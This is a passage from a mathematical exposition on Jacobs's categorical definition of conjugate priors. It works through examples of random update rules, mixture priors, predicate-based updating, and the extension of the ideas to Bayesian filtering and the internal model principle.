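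It would be conjugate if h could be random. After a reported head, h would add one to α with probability 9α/(9α + β), the probability that the face really was a head, and otherwise add one to β. From (1, 1), this gives (2, 1) with probability 0.9 and (1, 2) with probability 0.1. With a similar rule for reported tails, this h satisfies the conjugacy equation at every pair (α, β). The proof of Theorem 6.3 requires only that the starting hyperparameter be deterministic, so the theorem also holds for this h, and the first posterior is correct.

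The second one is wrong. If another reported head arrives, applying the random h again takes (2, 1) to (3, 1) with probability 18/19 and otherwise to (2, 2). It takes (1, 2) to (2, 2) with probability 9/11 and otherwise to (1, 3). The true posterior is proportional to (0.1 + 0.8x)², which is a mixture of the same three beta distributions but with different weights:

| | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 3) | density at x = 0 |
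|---|---|---|---|---|
| random h applied twice | 0.853 | 0.129 | 0.018 | 3/55 |
| true posterior | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 3/91 |

The iterated answer overstates the density at x = 0 by about two thirds. As with the randomly chosen prior in the discussion of Theorem 6.3, the mistake is leaving the weights unchanged. A second reported head has probability 19/30 under Beta(2, 1) and 11/30 under Beta(1, 2), so the weights 0.9 and 0.1 should become 171/182 and 11/182 before the second update.

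The derivation for two observations uses p₁ in both the prediction q(p₁, y₂) and the update h(p₁, y₂), so h should be deterministic to give p₁ a single value. Jacobs puts the word "deterministic" in brackets in his definition, and his main theorem doesn't depend on it. But the condition matters as soon as there is a second observation, so the definition should state it without brackets.

### Mixtures of conjugate priors

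The usual fix is to track the weights. *The Bayesian Way* explains that if a prior is a finite mixture of conjugate priors, the posterior is a mixture too. One updates each component with h, multiplies its weight by the probability that component gave to the observation, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) points out that components that predicted the data better gain weight even when the analyst has fixed the initial weights. Mixtures can also represent priors that no single member of the family can, such as one with two peaks.

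In Jacobs's terms, the repair enlarges P. A hyperparameter becomes a finite list of pairs (α, β) with their weights, c sends the list to the mixture, and h is an ordinary function again. The list stays the same length when tosses are reported accurately. For the misreported coin, each report splits every component in two, but many of the results coincide, so a single beta distribution becomes a mixture of m + 1 components after m reports.

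The misreported coin also has a conjugate family whose labels do not grow. Take densities proportional to

(0.1 + 0.8x)^a · (0.9 − 0.8x)^b,

and let h add one to a for a reported head and one to b for a reported tail. The flat prior is (0, 0), and two reported heads lead to (2, 0), whose density at x = 0 is the correct 3/91. This is Raiffa and Schlaifer's recipe applied to the reports instead of the tosses. The price is a less convenient density, since the constant that makes its area 1 requires an integral of r^a · (1 − r)^b from 0.1 to 0.9 rather than from 0 to 1.

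## What part does the definition play in Jacobs's work and in later research?

Jacobs wrote the paper as part of a longer effort to rebuild probability theory on channels. Its background is effectus theory, a branch of category theory that treats classical, probabilistic and quantum logic together. Effectus theory pairs states with predicates. A predicate on X gives each x in X a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the degree to which a statement holds at x. Channels carry states forward, from causes to observations, and predicates backward. Jacobs and Zanasi's account of Bayesian reasoning uses the same two directions, and Cho and Jacobs supply the diagrams for inversion.

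Cho and Jacobs also wrote EfProb, a Python library for calculating with states and channels. Jacobs uses it to invert the Flip channel for a head and then three tails, starting from a flat prior. The curves match the beta distributions that the counting rule gives. The program does not use the beta formula, so the match is a separate check on that rule.

### Conjugacy as an update with a predicate

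The preprint's section on logic restates conjugacy with predicates. The validity of a predicate r in a state ω, written ω ⊨ r, is its average value, Σₓ ω(x) · r(x). Updating ω with r multiplies each probability by r(x) and rescales:

ω|ᵣ(x) = ω(x) · r(x) / (ω ⊨ r).

The statement "the observation is y" is a predicate on O, with value 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. Pulling it back along the model d gives a predicate on X, whose value at x is the likelihood d(x)(y). If r is this pulled-back predicate and y has positive predictive probability, a conjugate pair satisfies

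c(h(p, y)) = c(p)|ᵣ.

The statement "the observation is a head" becomes a predicate with value 0.5 at the fair coin and 0.9 at the loaded one. For the bag in which three quarters of the coins are fair, its validity is 0.6, which is the predictive probability of a head. For the coin of unknown bias x, the same statement becomes the predicate with value x, and updating Beta(α, β) with it gives Beta(α + 1, β).

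Jacobs likes this version because the same family appears on both sides of the equation, which makes the closure property easy to see. He also suggests using it to look for h by calculating the updated state and hoping it has the same form as the prior. This is the closest he comes to advice on finding conjugate priors.

The logical version is easier to read than the original equation but less general, since it requires dividing by the validity. For continuous observations, Jacobs replaces the statement that a reading is exactly y, which has probability zero for every x, with the density of y given x. A density can exceed 1 (for normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, it peaks at about 4), so it may not be a predicate. The update still works because rescaling removes any constant factor.

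Predicates also simplify repeated observations. Updating with r and then with s is the same as updating once with their product. In the preprint, Jacobs uses this to define a sufficient statistic by splitting the likelihood of m observations into two factors:

s(y₁, …, yₘ) · q(x, t(y₁, …, yₘ)).

The first factor doesn't involve x, so it drops out of the update, which then depends on the data only through the summary t. For normal readings with known noise, s contains the sum of the squared readings, and q depends only on their sum and their number. Because this definition doesn't refer to the prior, it avoids the problem that point-mass priors caused for the definition based on h.

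### Laplace's rule and a pair of dependent coins

Jacobs (2025) still uses conjugacy in *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions*. He writes the update of a beta prior on binomial data as a formula for a Bayesian inversion and uses it to explain Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow after it has risen on K mornings in a row. In his account, the rule is the mean of the posterior, which is (α + n)/(α + β + K) after n successes in K trials. With a flat prior and K sunrises, this mean is Laplace's answer, (K + 1)/(K + 2).

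The Dirichlet case is similar. The hyperparameters are again the numbers of balls of each colour in an urn, and the posterior mean is the proportion of each colour after the observed balls are added.

The paper mainly studies a model to which the Dirichlet family is not conjugate. Someone throws a four-sided die with faces 00, 01, 10 and 11, and records only how many 1s came up in the first position and how many in the second. If two throws give one 1 in each position, the faces could have been 00 and 11, or 01 and 10. The posterior from a Dirichlet prior is therefore a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions rather than a single one.

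Jacobs gives a formula for the posterior mean that pools the possible explanations without weighting them. This is correct here if the starting urn has one ball for each face, but in general the explanations must be weighted by their probabilities, as with the misreported coin. If the urn starts with two balls for 00 and one for each other face, the pair 00 and 11 is twice as probable as the pair 01 and 10. The expected probability of 00 is then 8/21, or about 0.38, while the formula gives 5/14, or about 0.36.

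Jacobs also points out that a simple rule of succession does not require conjugacy. Suppose a source emits a Poisson number of particles with mean 10, and a detector catches each one with probability 0.8. If it catches 7, the expected number emitted is 7 + 0.2 · 10 = 9. The posterior is a Poisson distribution shifted up by 7, which is outside the Poisson family.

### Reading a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

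Jacobs starts from a prior family and a model and looks for an update rule, whereas Virgo and colleagues start from the update rule. They take a machine, which is a set of internal states with a rule for changing state after each input, and ask whether its states can be consistently treated as beliefs. This requires two channels, an interpretation map that sends each machine state to a distribution over some hidden quantity and a model that sends each value of that quantity to a distribution over inputs.

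In Jacobs's terms, these channels are c and d, the machine's states are hyperparameters, and its rule is h. If the machine is deterministic and the hidden quantity never changes, the condition for a consistent interpretation is exactly Jacobs's conjugacy equation.

One of their machines receives inputs of +1 and −1 and stores only k, the surplus of +1s over −1s. Suppose there are two hypotheses, under which +1 has probability 0.75 or 0.25. Each +1 triples the odds of the first hypothesis, and each −1 divides them by three. If the odds are even at k = 0, the probability of the first hypothesis is

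3^k / (1 + 3^k).

(The formula in their preprint swaps the two hypotheses and gives them probabilities that add up to only 1/2.) At k = 2 the probability is 0.9, so the predictive probability of +1 is 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.7. A +1 moves the machine to k = 3, where the first hypothesis has probability 27/28. The conjugacy equation for this step is

0.9 · 0.75 = 0.7 · 27/28,

and both sides equal 0.675.

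The machine's rule limits which hypotheses one can use. In the earlier example of the fair and loaded coins, with heads as +1, a head multiplies the odds of the loaded coin by 1.8, and a tail multiplies them by 0.2. A head followed by a tail leaves k unchanged but multiplies the odds by 0.36. Someone unsure which coin it is therefore can't work out the odds from k alone.

Many other pairs of biases do fit. If the two biases are 0.9 and 0.1, the state k = 2 represents a probability of 81/82 instead of 0.9. A machine that counts both inputs has even more interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that it can inherit the two-hypothesis interpretation from the surplus machine, because its state determines the surplus. It also has the usual beta interpretation. The state (4, 2) could represent a Beta(4, 2) distribution over all biases from 0 to 1, or a probability of 0.9 for one of the two biases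 in the earlier pair.

The machine's behaviour cannot determine which interpretation is right. Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine might determine it, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for. They compare their approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, since they treat having beliefs as partly a matter of interpretation. But whether a given interpretation is consistent has a definite answer.

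Whether a system has a consistent interpretation does not depend on its real environment. If +1 and −1 strictly alternate, one can still interpret the surplus machine as reasoning about independent tosses, although that assumption is false. A consistent interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a system knows anything about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with the free energy principle, which also treats a system's internal states as beliefs but derives the model from how the system and its environment actually behave. They prefer to keep the model separate from the actual behavior, because a system can reason consistently from false assumptions.

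### Machines that change state at random

Virgo and colleagues also allow the machine's rule to be random, and for this case they strengthen the condition. In the discrete case, if input y can take the machine from state p to state p′, then

c(p)(x) · d(x)(y) = (d ∘ c)(p)(y) · c(p′)(x) for every x.

Every state the machine might enter must therefore represent the correct posterior, whereas Jacobs's equation with a random h requires only that the distributions those states represent average to the correct posterior.

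In the misreported coin example, the random rule is correct only on average after one reported head, since neither Beta(2, 1) nor Beta(1, 2) is the right posterior by itself. The rule satisfies Jacobs's equation but fails the stronger condition. Since applying the rule twice gives a wrong answer, the stronger condition is better for a machine that has to keep updating.

The condition depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues conclude that if every state of a discrete machine can follow every other state on every input, then all the states must represent the same belief. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other state would therefore have no interpretation in which it learns. Physical devices are rarely free of noise, so exact consistency is a very demanding standard for them. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions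 to exist for approximate inference but leave them to later work.

### Hidden states that change

A conjugate prior describes beliefs about a fixed parameter. In Bayesian filtering, the hidden quantity can change between observations, as when someone tracks a moving object. Virgo and colleagues therefore replace d with a channel κ that takes the current hidden state x and produces both an observation y and the next hidden state x′. For a deterministic machine the condition becomes

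Σₓ c(p)(x) · κ(x)(x′, y) = q(p, y) · c(h(p, y))(x′),

where q(p, y) is the predictive probability of y. The new machine state now represents a belief about the next hidden state. If κ always leaves x unchanged, this is the conjugacy equation again.

Suppose the bias in the surplus example switches between 0.75 and 0.25 with probability 0.1 after each input. Starting from even odds, a +1 raises the probability of the higher bias to 0.75, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.7. A −1 then lowers it to 0.4375, and the next possible switch raises it to 0.45. If the −1 comes first, the final probability is 0.55, because the later input is stronger evidence of the current bias. The surplus is zero in both cases, so the surplus machine cannot track a bias that changes in this way.

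Virgo and colleagues prove that a deterministic machine satisfying the filtering condition gives the correct belief about the final hidden state after any sequence of inputs. They took the idea for the proof from Jacobs's Theorem 6.3.

Virgo later derived the filtering condition from a more general construction. For any hidden process, an ideal observer has all the distributions over the hidden states as its states and updates by Bayes' rule. A simpler machine tracks the process correctly if a function maps its states to the observer's states consistently with the updates. Virgo shows that such functions correspond exactly to channels from the machine's states to the hidden states that satisfy the filtering condition. Category theorists call such a systematic correspondence an adjunction. Conjugate priors are the special case in which the hidden state is fixed. Jacobs takes his equation as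 a definition and proves that it gives Bayesian inversions, whereas Virgo derives that equation from the ideal observer.

Virgo's main example is the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control theory, whose state consists of the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. In the earlier example of a normal prior, a reading of 2 moved the mean from 0 to 1 and reduced the variance from 1 to 1/2. If the object then takes a random step with mean 0 and variance 1/2, the variance returns to 1, and the next reading will again move the mean halfway to the reading. If the quantity is fixed, the variance keeps shrinking and each new reading moves the mean a smaller fraction of the way.

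*Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* (Bannai and Kurisaki, 2026) extends filtering to models with feedback, where earlier observations can affect how the hidden state moves or how the instrument measures it. An example is a vehicle that someone steers in response to its readings. Earlier categorical work on filters assumed that the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, which is false for such a vehicle.

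Bannai and Kurisaki, like Jacobs, treat the prior as a channel from a space of parameters, and they adapt Cho and Jacobs's inversion to this channel. Their parameters, however, include the whole record of observations, which grows at every step. Their general result therefore gives correct posteriors but does not make them any shorter to describe, much like the conjugate family whose hyperparameters are sequences of observations. For linear models with normal noise, they recover a Kalman filter, which describes the belief with only a mean and a covariance.

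### The internal model principle

In control theory, the internal model principle is a group of results about controllers that keep a system on target despite outside disturbances. Under certain assumptions, such a controller must contain a model of whatever causes the disturbances. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri and colleagues investigate whether this kind of model is related to the models in Bayesian inference.

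In their definition, for systems that run without inputs, one system models another if its states are a simplified version of the other's and the two stay in step. For example, if the environment is a twelve-hour clock and a controller alternates between two states, "even" and "odd", the controller models the clock because advancing the clock and then checking whether the hour is even gives the same result as checking first and then switching the controller's state.

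To obtain beliefs, Baltieri and colleagues reverse the simplification. The state "even" then represents the set of six even hours, without probabilities. They take Jacobs's definition of a conjugate prior, extend it to filtering as Virgo and colleagues had done, and apply it to channels that produce sets of possibilities. They prove that every model of this kind between systems without inputs gives a consistent filtering interpretation.

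To apply the theorem to a controller, Baltieri and colleagues assume that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without responding to the plant, the part of the system it controls. Under these assumptions, the controller models the whole system, including itself. The classical result, that the controller models only the environment, also requires each state of the environment to occur with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this further assumption hard to justify.

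The filtering in this theorem involves no learning from observations. The interpretation replaces the clock's real movement with a vaguer model in which any odd hour can follow any even hour. Under that model, even someone who knows it is four o'clock can't tell which odd hour comes next, so the observation leaves the posterior unchanged. The beliefs also never overlap, whereas two beta distributions can both give weight to the same bias. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge both limits and conclude that Bayesian interpretations are the more general notion of a model. Their assumptions also exclude a common kind of controller, one that must keep measuring and correcting to stop noise from pushing the system off target.
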